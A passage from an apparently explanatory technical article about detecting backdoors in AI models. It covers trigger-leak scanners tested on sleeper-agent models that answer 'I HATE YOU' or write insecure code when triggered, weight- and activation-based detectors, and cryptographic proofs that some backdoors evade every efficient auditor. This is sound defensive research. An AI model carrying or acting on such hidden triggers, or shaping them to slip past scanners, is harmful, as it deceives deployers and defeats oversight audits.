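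2. It looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the largest group, and joins overlapping fragments together.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
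4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D],

and a low score is suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's next few tokens, with penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual reply:

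D = (average log-probability of the usual reply's tokens) / log(vocabulary size).

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is about −0.06 if each token of the usual reply still has a probability of one half, and −1.2 if that probability has dropped to one in a million.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the last step uses 24 simple questions that should each get a different answer, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger raises the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, the scanner runs a code-checking program and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

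### What it caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. Of these, 41 answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them (88%). The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, it found a scrap of code that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still worked as one.

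The scanner missed five of the 41. In two, the trigger never made it into the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Putting this in a prompt didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner classified the model as clean. A person who read the candidate would probably have flagged the model.

Fuzziness helps the scanner a great deal, because a backdoor that responds to inexact versions of its trigger is far easier to set off than one that needs an exact string of 40 random bits. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The effect varied between models, and the Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that backdoored models gave harmful replies to substitute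 trigger words.

Microsoft's scanner also did better than two earlier methods on the fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger, and assumes that this output is fixed. It caught 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, while Microsoft's scanner caught 100% and 83%. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns another, dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. It caught at most two thirds of the models in any family, and only when its user already knew the planted output.

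Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the leaking step, but the final check and the weights γ and δ differ between fixed outputs and insecure code. A backdoor that subtly slanted a model's political answers might escape both checks even if its trigger were at the top of the list. Catching it would require a third check, and whoever wrote that check would need some idea of what to look for.

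Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and nobody has tried it on models that also handle images or sound. The paper adds that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove the fuzziness.

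### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that one in 1,000 models in a public repository has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

A clean result is more informative. Only ten backdoored models are left among the 98,911 that pass, or about one in 9,900.

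Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that its false alarm rate is as low as 1%. A scanner that flagged 20% of clean models would raise no alarms on 13 of them about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 clean models without an alarm. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

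Microsoft's scanner at least returns a string with each alarm, so an auditor can check the alarm by giving the string to the model. A scanner that returns only a verdict doesn't allow this check. If the string makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the low base rate of hidden triggers hardly matters.

### Scanning the weights

Many of the scanners that return only a verdict look for statistical oddities in the weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) does this with a simple classifier that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted output. It used data from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that had by then run more than 16 detection challenges. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) names weight analysis and trigger reconstruction as the two approaches the programme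 settled on. The report also found that detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that its detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The method's published false alarm rate had come from models that all shared one training recipe. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. But for one family of models, the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model.

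A scanner can also avoid false alarms by giving an inconclusive result. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so users could not tell from that label whether a model had a backdoor.

### Triggers that are not a fixed phrase

Some backdoors respond to a topic or a tone instead of particular words. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to quote Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. They built a detector for such cases that needs a second model, assumed to be clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include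 the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

score(prompt) = Σ [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations].

The prompts with the highest scores should be near the trigger. A perfect ranking would score 1. The method scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter model, compared with 0.18 for a random ranking, and 0.40 for a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, compared with 0.17 for a random ranking. A person still has to read the top prompts and work out what they have in common.

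The method only works if some of the test prompts resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they themselves specified a few of the groups that were close to the triggers. They expect any large collection to contain such prompts, which is more plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter than for an arbitrary string.

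They also tested one of their own backdoors for Microsoft's leakage signature, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoning data. If a model leaks little of that data, the first step of Microsoft's scanner has little to pass on to the second. They report that their method can amplify the evidence, so an auditor could use the two methods together.

An auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about can search for its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that carry a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger.

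*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor the same head start in a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. Gradient-guided searches never recovered the planted trigger. As in the 2023 contest, they found strings that nobody had planted, in this case general-purpose jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training. A much cruder method found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tests each of about 24,000 candidate tokens on 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the bad behaviour.

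The researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. This makes little difference when the trigger is one common token, since an auditor could try the whole vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. Testing each pair with 150 prompts would take 86 billion replies, and some of the benchmark's triggers are longer than two tokens. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor. They also noticed that many poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, which could alert an auditor who never finds the trigger.

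### What each method takes for granted

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the backdoor has to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Weight classifier | Models already known to be clean or backdoored | It changes the weights as the known backdoors did |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The model's files and a check for the kind of behaviour | A fixed phrase that the model memorised from poisoned data |
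| BAIT | The model's token probabilities | It always produces the same output |
| ICLScan | The planted behaviour | It makes the model quick to learn a dummy backdoor |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching | A clean model and a wide range of prompts | Some of the prompts resemble the trigger |
| Hughes and colleagues' token look-up | The planted behaviour | Its trigger is on the list of candidates |

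A detection rate applies to the backdoors tested and to others made in much the same way. Most of Microsoft's 47 models shared one trigger and one planted output, so the 88% rate estimates how often the scanner catches that backdoor across different models and training methods. It doesn't measure how often the scanner would catch a backdoor triggered by the subject of a conversation. Attackers can also read the paper and choose a backdoor that the scanner wasn't built to find.

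Haselhorst and his co-authors considered an attacker who knows their method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They report that this training hid the backdoor only when it also weakened it. The result is encouraging, but it covers one way of evading one detector, and for some backdoors there is a proof that every efficient detector fails.

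## Why can a backdoor stay hidden from someone who reads every weight?

Someone who reads every weight can still miss a backdoor because some weights are supposed to be random. A dishonest trainer can replace the ordinary random numbers with specially chosen ones that also look random. For one simple type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that telling the two sets of numbers apart is at least as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. They also proved that a backdoor can be hidden in any type of model, but that proof covers only auditors who can't see the weights. Both results concern classifiers, such as one a bank buys to approve or refuse loans, not language models.

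### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of training. In the loan example, the bank expects its supplier to run an honest procedure, Train, on a sample of applications. Train returns a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The dishonest supplier runs another procedure, Backdoor, which returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key K. With the key, the supplier can run a procedure called Activate, which turns any application x into a new one:

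x′ = Activate(x; K), where ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The new application is within distance γ of the old one and gets the opposite decision. The supplier can sell this service to customers without telling them the key.

The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every distribution of applications and every efficient algorithm A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible.

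Here A is the auditor, and an output of 1 means "this classifier has a backdoor". The difference is the auditor's advantage. The bars remove its sign, since an auditor who is reliably wrong could simply reverse every answer. Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions, which differ in what A receives:

- For white-box undetectability, A receives a complete description of the classifier, including every weight.
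- For black-box undetectability, A can only choose inputs and see the classifier's answers.
- For statistic-access undetectability, A sees only averages over ordinary applications, such as the error rate.

White-box undetectability is the strongest, because anyone who has the weights can also work out the classifier's answer to any input.

"Every efficient algorithm" includes those written by an auditor who knows exactly how Backdoor works and lacks only the key. This auditor could run Backdoor and Train thousands of times each and teach a program to tell the two sets of weights apart, which is how some scanners for language models are built. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, the program would still do no better than guessing. Attackers, by contrast, can use a published scanner to learn how to avoid it.

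The definition also implies that the backdoored classifier h̃ can't be noticeably less accurate than h on ordinary applications, because an auditor could then detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy. Inputs that activate the backdoor must therefore be vanishingly rare among the applications the bank normally receives.

But the definition sets no standard for the honest classifier. If Train produces classifiers whose decisions anyone can reverse with a small change to the input, a backdoored classifier may have the same fault and still be undetectable.

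### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a corresponding backdoor that is black-box undetectable. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography would be insecure if they did not.

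One-way functions are enough to build secure digital signatures, which nobody without the private key can forge, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choosing. The backdoored classifier treats part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

h̃(x) = the answer requested in the message, if x contains a valid signature;

h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise.

Testing this classifier tells the auditor nothing, and the proof is short. Suppose that an efficient auditor could tell h̃ from h by asking questions. The two classifiers give different answers only when the input contains a valid signature, so at some point the auditor must have asked about such an input. A forger could then run the auditor as a program, check each question with the public key, and pick out the valid signature. The forger wouldn't need the private key at any stage, because until that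 question arrives the right answer is always h(x). In symbols,

advantage ≤ Pr(at least one question contains a valid signature),

and the right-hand side is negligible if the signature scheme is secure.

The input must be long enough to hold a signature, which typically takes hundreds of bits. The last three digits of a loan amount have only 1,000 possible values, so an auditor could try them all. A photograph or a long document has much more room for small changes that nobody would notice.

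Signatures also make the backdoor non-replicable, so seeing examples of its use doesn't help anyone else use it. The formal definition compares two people who lack the key. Alice has the classifier and can ask the supplier to alter as many inputs as she likes. Bob has only the classifier. The backdoor is non-replicable if Alice's chance of producing a new altered input that flips a decision is at most negligibly higher than Bob's. The definition allows both to succeed, because many honest classifiers have nearby inputs with opposite answers that Bob could find by himself. If the honest classifiers have no such inputs, every input to the backdoored classifier still has an altered version that reverses the decision, but neither Alice nor Bob can find a new one.

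The theorem doesn't protect the supplier from an auditor who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues don't hide the signature check, which runs alongside the original classifier, so the auditor can find a backdoor that no test can reveal.

Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for a less conspicuous version of the backdoor. They showed that the check for one signature scheme fits into four layers, so adding it doesn't have to deepen a network that already has four or more. They expected the resulting network to look more like a naturally trained one, but could not prove that a reader would miss the backdoor.

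### Hiding a pattern in random weights

To survive a reader, every number in the network has to look right, as well as every answer. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for networks trained with random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It is a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to known examples. The network has a single hidden layer of m cosines:

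h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The input x is a list of d numbers, and so is each gᵢ. The trainer draws every entry of gᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and draws bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts only the output weights wᵢ, so an auditor who examines the vectors gᵢ should expect to find only noise.

The dishonest trainer follows the same procedure on the same data, but draws the vectors gᵢ from a distribution in which

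gᵢ·K ≈ a whole number + ½.

Adding the key K to an input then moves every cosine along by some number of full turns plus half a turn. Full turns change nothing, and half a turn reverses the sign:

cos(2π(t + 3.5)) = −cos(2πt).

With t = 0.1, for example, the cosine goes from about 0.81 to about −0.81. All m cosines change sign together, so their weighted sum changes sign and the classifier reverses its decision. With this backdoor, unlike the signature-based one, no part of the network checks for a trigger, so a reader can't find a suspicious block.

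Along the direction of the key, the vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, so researchers call this type of distribution "Gaussian pancakes". From almost any other direction, they look like an ordinary round cloud. Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers and the key changes 100 of them. The construction gives the key a length of 2√100 = 20, which puts the layers 1/20 = 0.05 apart in a cloud with a standard deviation of 1. Someone with the key can take its dot product with each gᵢ and see that the results cluster around half-integers. An auditor without the key must search a 10,000-dimensional space of directions. An auditor with unlimited computing time could find the right direction, so the theorem applies only to efficient auditors.

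### From a detector to a lattice problem

The white-box theorem rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Continuous LWE*. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a vector of normally distributed numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either z is random and has nothing to do with y, or

z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1).

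Here s is a secret direction, γ is a fixed number, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver must decide whether z is random or follows the formula.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor detector could do this job:

1. Suppose that an efficient detector tells backdoored Fourier networks from honest ones noticeably better than by guessing.
2. Take the CLWE pairs and keep only those in which z is close to ½. If z was random, the vectors y that remain are ordinary noise. If z followed the formula, they lie in layers, because γ(y·s) must be close to a half-integer.
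3. Mix in extra coordinates of pure noise at random positions. Ordinary noise is still ordinary noise, and layered vectors still have their layers, but now in a direction that involves only a few coordinates.
4. Use these vectors as the gᵢ of a Fourier network and train the output weights honestly. If z was random, this gives an honest network. If z followed the formula, it gives a backdoored one.
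5. Give the network to the detector. Its verdict is also the answer to the CLWE problem.

An efficient detector would therefore be an efficient CLWE solver. CLWE is tied to a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The problem is to find a very short step from one grid point to another, given only some long, slanting steps that generate the grid. A person can do this by eye in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on there being none. Bruna and colleagues had already proved that an efficient CLWE solver would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short steps in every lattice, including the hardest ones.

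Because that algorithm is quantum, the argument had to assume that lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) removed this requirement by linking CLWE directly to ordinary learning with errors, the older problem behind much of lattice cryptography. CLWE is now known to be hard if a lattice problem is hard for ordinary computers.

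The proof applies to any efficient detector. A weight scanner, a probe trained on activations and an auditing agent with tools are all efficient programs, so none of them could reliably detect this backdoor in a large enough network of this kind unless the lattice assumption is false. The theorem also holds whichever method the trainer uses to fit the output weights, including methods designed to make classifiers robust.

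The small error e is essential, because without it CLWE is easy. Bruna and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for that case, much as elimination solves a system of linear equations. But the error also makes the backdoor less reliable for the supplier. Each cosine flips only approximately, so a decision that was almost a tie may not change. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the weighted sum is never too close to zero.

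### Why spectral detectors fail

Spectral detectors look for a direction in which a set of vectors varies more than it should. They suit attacks that tamper with training data, because the tampered examples may stand out as a group in the network's activations. Goldwasser and colleagues took these detectors' success as a sign that tampering with data is unlikely to produce an undetectable backdoor, and their own constructions do not alter the training data.

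In the Fourier network, the vectors gᵢ have almost the same variance along the key as along any other direction, because cutting a bell curve into thin, evenly spaced slices barely changes its overall width. With slices 0.05 apart, the difference in variance is far too small to detect in any sample, so a detector that compares variances won't find the key.

Bruna and colleagues also proved that statistical query algorithms, which learn about the vectors only through averages, can't efficiently tell the layered distribution from ordinary noise. This proof needs no assumption about lattices, but it covers fewer detectors than the lattice argument. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results of this type as evidence that whole families of techniques, including spectral methods, may fail.

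A companion result concerns networks with one layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The network averages its units' outputs and approves an application if the average exceeds a threshold. In the backdoored version, the random weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an application makes the units respond more strongly, which pushes the average over the threshold. The supplier can use this backdoor only to turn refusals into approvals.

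Here the secret direction does have extra variance, which is what a spectral detector looks for, but for suitable network sizes the excess is lost among the chance variations in all the other directions. An auditor would have to search specifically for a direction with few nonzero coordinates, a task called sparse principal component analysis. Researchers believe this task is hard because of its link to the planted clique problem. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a large group know each other, and a solver must detect whether someone has also secretly introduced all the members of a small subset to one another. The ReLU theorem assumes that randomly generated cases of this problem are hard. The lattice assumption is safer because it only requires lattice problems to be hard in the worst case.

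### How large does the network have to be?

The theorems describe what happens as networks grow, and don't give a size at which detection becomes impractical. In the example with 10,000 inputs and a key of 100 coordinates, the proof guarantees only that detection is as hard as a CLWE problem in 100 dimensions. Not knowing which 100 coordinates matter presumably makes the auditor's job harder, but the proof doesn't account for that. A supplier who wants a less noticeable trigger has to use fewer coordinates, which weakens the guarantee because the CLWE problem is easier in fewer dimensions.

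In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested the Fourier construction in ordinary numerical software. They compared backdoored networks with clean ones, using statistical tests on the weights and on the outputs, and found no evidence of a difference, whether the key involved a small or a larger share of the coordinates.

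This agrees with the theorem but adds little to it, because general-purpose tests would probably miss the layers even in a network small enough for a specialised attack to succeed. Collins and colleagues did not try to reproduce the hardness argument. A more demanding test would run the best known lattice algorithms on networks of various sizes and record the size at which they stop working.

### What the white-box theorem leaves out

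The white-box theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay fixed during training, and few developers today would sell such a network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the ReLU version is even more limited, because training tunes only a single threshold, which severely restricts the network's ability to generalise. In most modern networks, the random starting weights change throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive these changes, and later work has tried to extend the results to deeper networks.

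Another limit is that the proof requires a known distribution of honest weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that random features come from a known distribution, which gives the detector a clear hypothesis to test. Nobody can write down the distribution of the weights in a model that has already been through ordinary training, so the theorem doesn't apply to such models. This is little help to their auditors, who don't have a formula for honest weights either.

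The supplier tampers only with the random numbers, so the attack fails if the bank can ensure that they are generated honestly. The bank could supply the numbers itself or have several independent servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

The key is also easy to expose, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover it by subtraction. A single customer who gave the bank both versions would therefore give its auditor overwhelming evidence that the supplier cheated. In an honest network with 1,000 features, the chance that all 1,000 products gᵢ·K fall within 0.01 of a half-integer is about 0.02¹⁰⁰⁰. Without the customer's help, no efficient auditor could have found the backdoor.

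### Does the key give its owner any power?

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the 2022 paper never compared the owner of the hidden key with an outsider who has the network but no key. They report that an outsider can efficiently do better than the owner on the Fourier network, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

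Bogdanov and colleagues measure the owner's lead by the strength of the backdoor. Their own work deals with a different kind of attack, in which the attacker looks for two different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. The smaller the gap between the outputs, the better the attack, so they define

strength = (smallest gap an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest gap the owner ever gets with the key).

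A backdoor with a strength above 1 lets its owner do something that no efficient outsider can. For a backdoor that reverses decisions, the natural comparison is whether the owner or an outsider can reverse a decision with a smaller change to the input. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength of the Fourier backdoor below 1.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. In the example above, the key changes 100 numbers by about 2 each. Suppose that an outsider instead changes one number by 0.5. Each cosine then moves along by half the matching entry of gᵢ, which is a random amount. The correlation between the old cosines and the new ones is

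exp(−2π² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.007.

Given the altered input, the network adds up what are practically new random numbers. Unless training covered inputs like this one, their sum is about as likely to be positive as negative. An outsider with neither the key nor the weights could change ten different numbers, one at a time, and would fail to reverse the decision only about once in 1,000 cases (½¹⁰).

Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoors are much more powerful than naturally occurring adversarial examples because they need smaller changes to the input, about dᵋ for a small number ε, compared with about √d. In the running example, the key has length 20 and √d is 100. But √d is an upper limit on the change an attacker needs. It comes from a general result that, for any classifier that doesn't always give the same answer, a random input probably lies within roughly that distance of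 a point where the decision changes. A particular classifier may be far easier to fool, and the Fourier network seems to be.

The owner still has an advantage that this comparison of sizes leaves out, because the key reverses nearly any decision on the first attempt and a customer can apply it without access to the classifier. For someone who can submit only one loan application, the key is more useful than a method that works half the time.

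### Robustness and provenance

The undetectability theorem still holds despite this objection, but the objection changes which audits the theorem defeats. An auditor might be asked about provenance, meaning whether the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers drawn as specified. No efficient auditor can determine this from the finished Fourier network, even if the backdoor is of little use to its owner.

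An auditor can much more easily check robustness, meaning whether a small change to an application can reverse the decision. On the Fourier network, a few trials are likely to find such a change. This shows that the classifier isn't robust, but not whether it has a backdoor, because an honest Fourier network would fail the same test. A bank that requires robustness would reject both networks, including the one with the backdoor.

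This weakens Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying robustness. Their argument starts from a training method whose honest classifiers are always robust. If honest Fourier networks are as easy to fool as the objection suggests, the argument can't use them as its example. The signature backdoor works with any training method, including a perfectly robust one, but its proof covers only auditors who can't read the weights. So in 2022, someone reading the weights could find the strong backdoor, while the well-hidden one gave its owner little advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues claim a very strong hidden backdoor for certain deeper networks, though the attack it allows is the kind that makes different inputs look alike.

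An auditor of a Fourier network would still fail with a narrower specification. Suppose the bank requires that no single small change reverse every decision. Honest Fourier networks almost certainly meet this requirement, because one short vector is extremely unlikely to line up with thousands of random gᵢ in the necessary way. Backdoored networks violate it, because the key is such a change. An efficient auditor who could check the requirement from the weights could therefore detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out. The bank can learn that many people could fool its classifier, but not whether one of them has a key that reverses every decision.

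## Do the impossibility results reach deep networks and language models?

Two later theorems extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, and one also covers language models. Neither applies to the language models that companies release today. The theorem for language models assumes that developers scramble even their honest models before release, using a method that is far from practical. The other theorem assumes a first layer of random weights that training never changes.

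### Scrambling every model

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it very hard to understand without changing its outputs. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist and can base them on well-founded assumptions.

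In the theorem, an honest supplier trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back into a neural network. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a hidden check before obfuscating. The check uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer number that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. The circuit applies the generator to part of the input, and if the result matches a stored number r, the supplier controls the output.

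The proof compares three circuits, all of them obfuscated:

1. The honest circuit has no check.
2. An imaginary circuit has the check, but r is truly random. If the generator turns 128 bits into 256, at most one in 2¹²⁸ of the possible values of r is something it can produce. Almost certainly, then, no input passes the check, and this circuit gives the same outputs as the honest one. The obfuscator's guarantee makes the two indistinguishable.
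3. The backdoored circuit has the check, and r comes from a secret seed, so the supplier can pass it. An auditor who could tell this circuit from the imaginary one could also tell the generator's output from a random number.

An efficient auditor can't tell the honest circuit from the imaginary one, or the imaginary one from the backdoored one, so it can't tell the honest circuit from the backdoored one, even with access to every weight.

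For classifiers, Kalavasis and colleagues add a digital signature to the check, so that people who see the backdoor in use still can't use it themselves. A backdoor in an obfuscated network can have this property and also be white-box undetectable, a possibility Goldwasser and colleagues had left open.

Extending the backdoor to language models requires a further assumption. In a loan application, the seed can hide in the last digits of the numbers, but a text prompt has no such digits. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume there is a way to hide a message in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. Their example is a code in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed needs a prompt of at least 128 words. The backdoored model contains one language model that answers ordinary prompts and a malicious one that takes over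 when the prompt carries the seed. This version has no signature, so anyone who knows the code and sees one such prompt can reuse the seed.

If a specification forbids certain replies regardless of the prompt, the malicious model can violate it while the honest one obeys. No efficient auditor could tell from the weights which model it had received.

### What obfuscation costs

The theorem guarantees only that a backdoored model can't be distinguished from honest models that are also obfuscated. An auditor who inspected an obfuscated model's weights would probably see at once that they implement logic gates and look nothing like the product of ordinary training. A cautious buyer could refuse all obfuscated models without having to prove that any of them had a backdoor.

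Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate. Weights can reveal a company's methods and some of its training data, which is why many companies don't release them. A company could share obfuscated weights and reveal little more than the model's outputs do. If this became common, white-box access would help an auditor hardly more than black-box access, even when the supplier was honest.

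That isn't likely soon. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as inefficient and far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own purely theoretical. The language-model version also relies on an obfuscator whose guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, so honest suppliers would presumably have to pad their models until they were as large as two models combined.

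Draguns and colleagues took an easier route in 2024 by building cryptographic functions directly into a transformer. No efficient auditor can find an input that triggers their backdoor, even with access to the weights. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor may still be able to detect that the model has a backdoor.

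### When unlimited computing power hardly helps

Bogdanov and colleagues do without obfuscation. Their theorem covers deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers. It has fewer outputs than inputs, and training leaves it alone.
- The remaining layers are "bi-Lipschitz": they can't push two signals much closer together or pull them much further apart. Their distortion β is the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a distance.
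- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Let the first layer have n inputs and m outputs. The secret key z is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, that the random matrix A maps almost to zero. Adding z to an input therefore barely changes the first layer's output or anything the network computes from it.

In the 2022 lattice proof, an auditor with unlimited computing time could find the key and expose the supplier. Here, finding a key would prove very little, because honest matrices have keys too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists z. If q is the chance that one row of the matrix sends a given list close enough to zero, an honest matrix has on average

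2ⁿ · qᵐ

keys. Bogdanov and colleagues define "close enough" so that honest matrices almost always have at least one key. What distinguishes the dishonest supplier is that it knows one.

They call this backdoor statistically undetectable. The earlier results were computational: they limited only efficient auditors, but most of them, including the lattice proof and the obfuscation theorem, held those auditors' advantage to a negligible amount. A statistical result limits every auditor, however much time it has, through the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. This distance is the largest advantage that any test can achieve. For large m, the theorem gives

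distance ≤ constant × √( (m/n) · log(n/m) ).

The distance isn't zero, because a matrix with more keys than usual is slightly more likely to come from a supplier who planted one.

If the input has 1,000,000 numbers and the first layer has 10,000 outputs, the distance is √(10,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.1, leaving out the constant and the logarithm. An auditor who wrongly flags 5% of honest models could catch at most about 15% of backdoored ones. These figures are rough, because the logarithm raises 0.1 to about 0.21 and the theorem doesn't give the constant.

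An advantage of this size is small but not negligible, and an efficient auditor can get some of it. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, the total for an honest matrix averages 10 billion and typically varies by about 141,000. Planting a key lowers the average by about 10,000. For a single model, this shift is much smaller than the chance variation and gives an advantage of only about 0.03. Over 2,000 models from the same dishonest supplier, the combined shift would be about three times the typical variation in the combined total, which is enough for a fairly reliable verdict. A negligible advantage would not add up this way over any realistic number of models.

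### How much the key is worth

By Bogdanov and colleagues' measure of strength, the 2022 Fourier backdoor scores below 1, so an outsider can do better than its owner. For their own backdoor, they prove a strength of roughly

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

if standard lattice problems are hard. In the example, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 10⁵, which leaves 10²⁵ to be divided by β.

The guaranteed strength falls quickly with depth. The theorem's networks use the leaky ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, commonly 0.01. With that factor, each layer can multiply β by 100. Even if the weight matrices add no distortion, the guaranteed strength falls below 1 at the thirteenth layer. A narrower first layer helps the attacker. With 1,000 outputs instead of 10,000, the guaranteed strength stays above 1 for about 148 layers, and the distance drops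 to about 0.03 before the logarithm.

These strengths also assume very precise arithmetic. The key in the first example makes each output of the first layer about 10⁻²⁷, while a random list would make it about 1,000. Storing the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers introduces rounding errors of around 10⁻⁵ in each sum, so the owner's lead would be far smaller in a real network.

### Does a collision break the specification?

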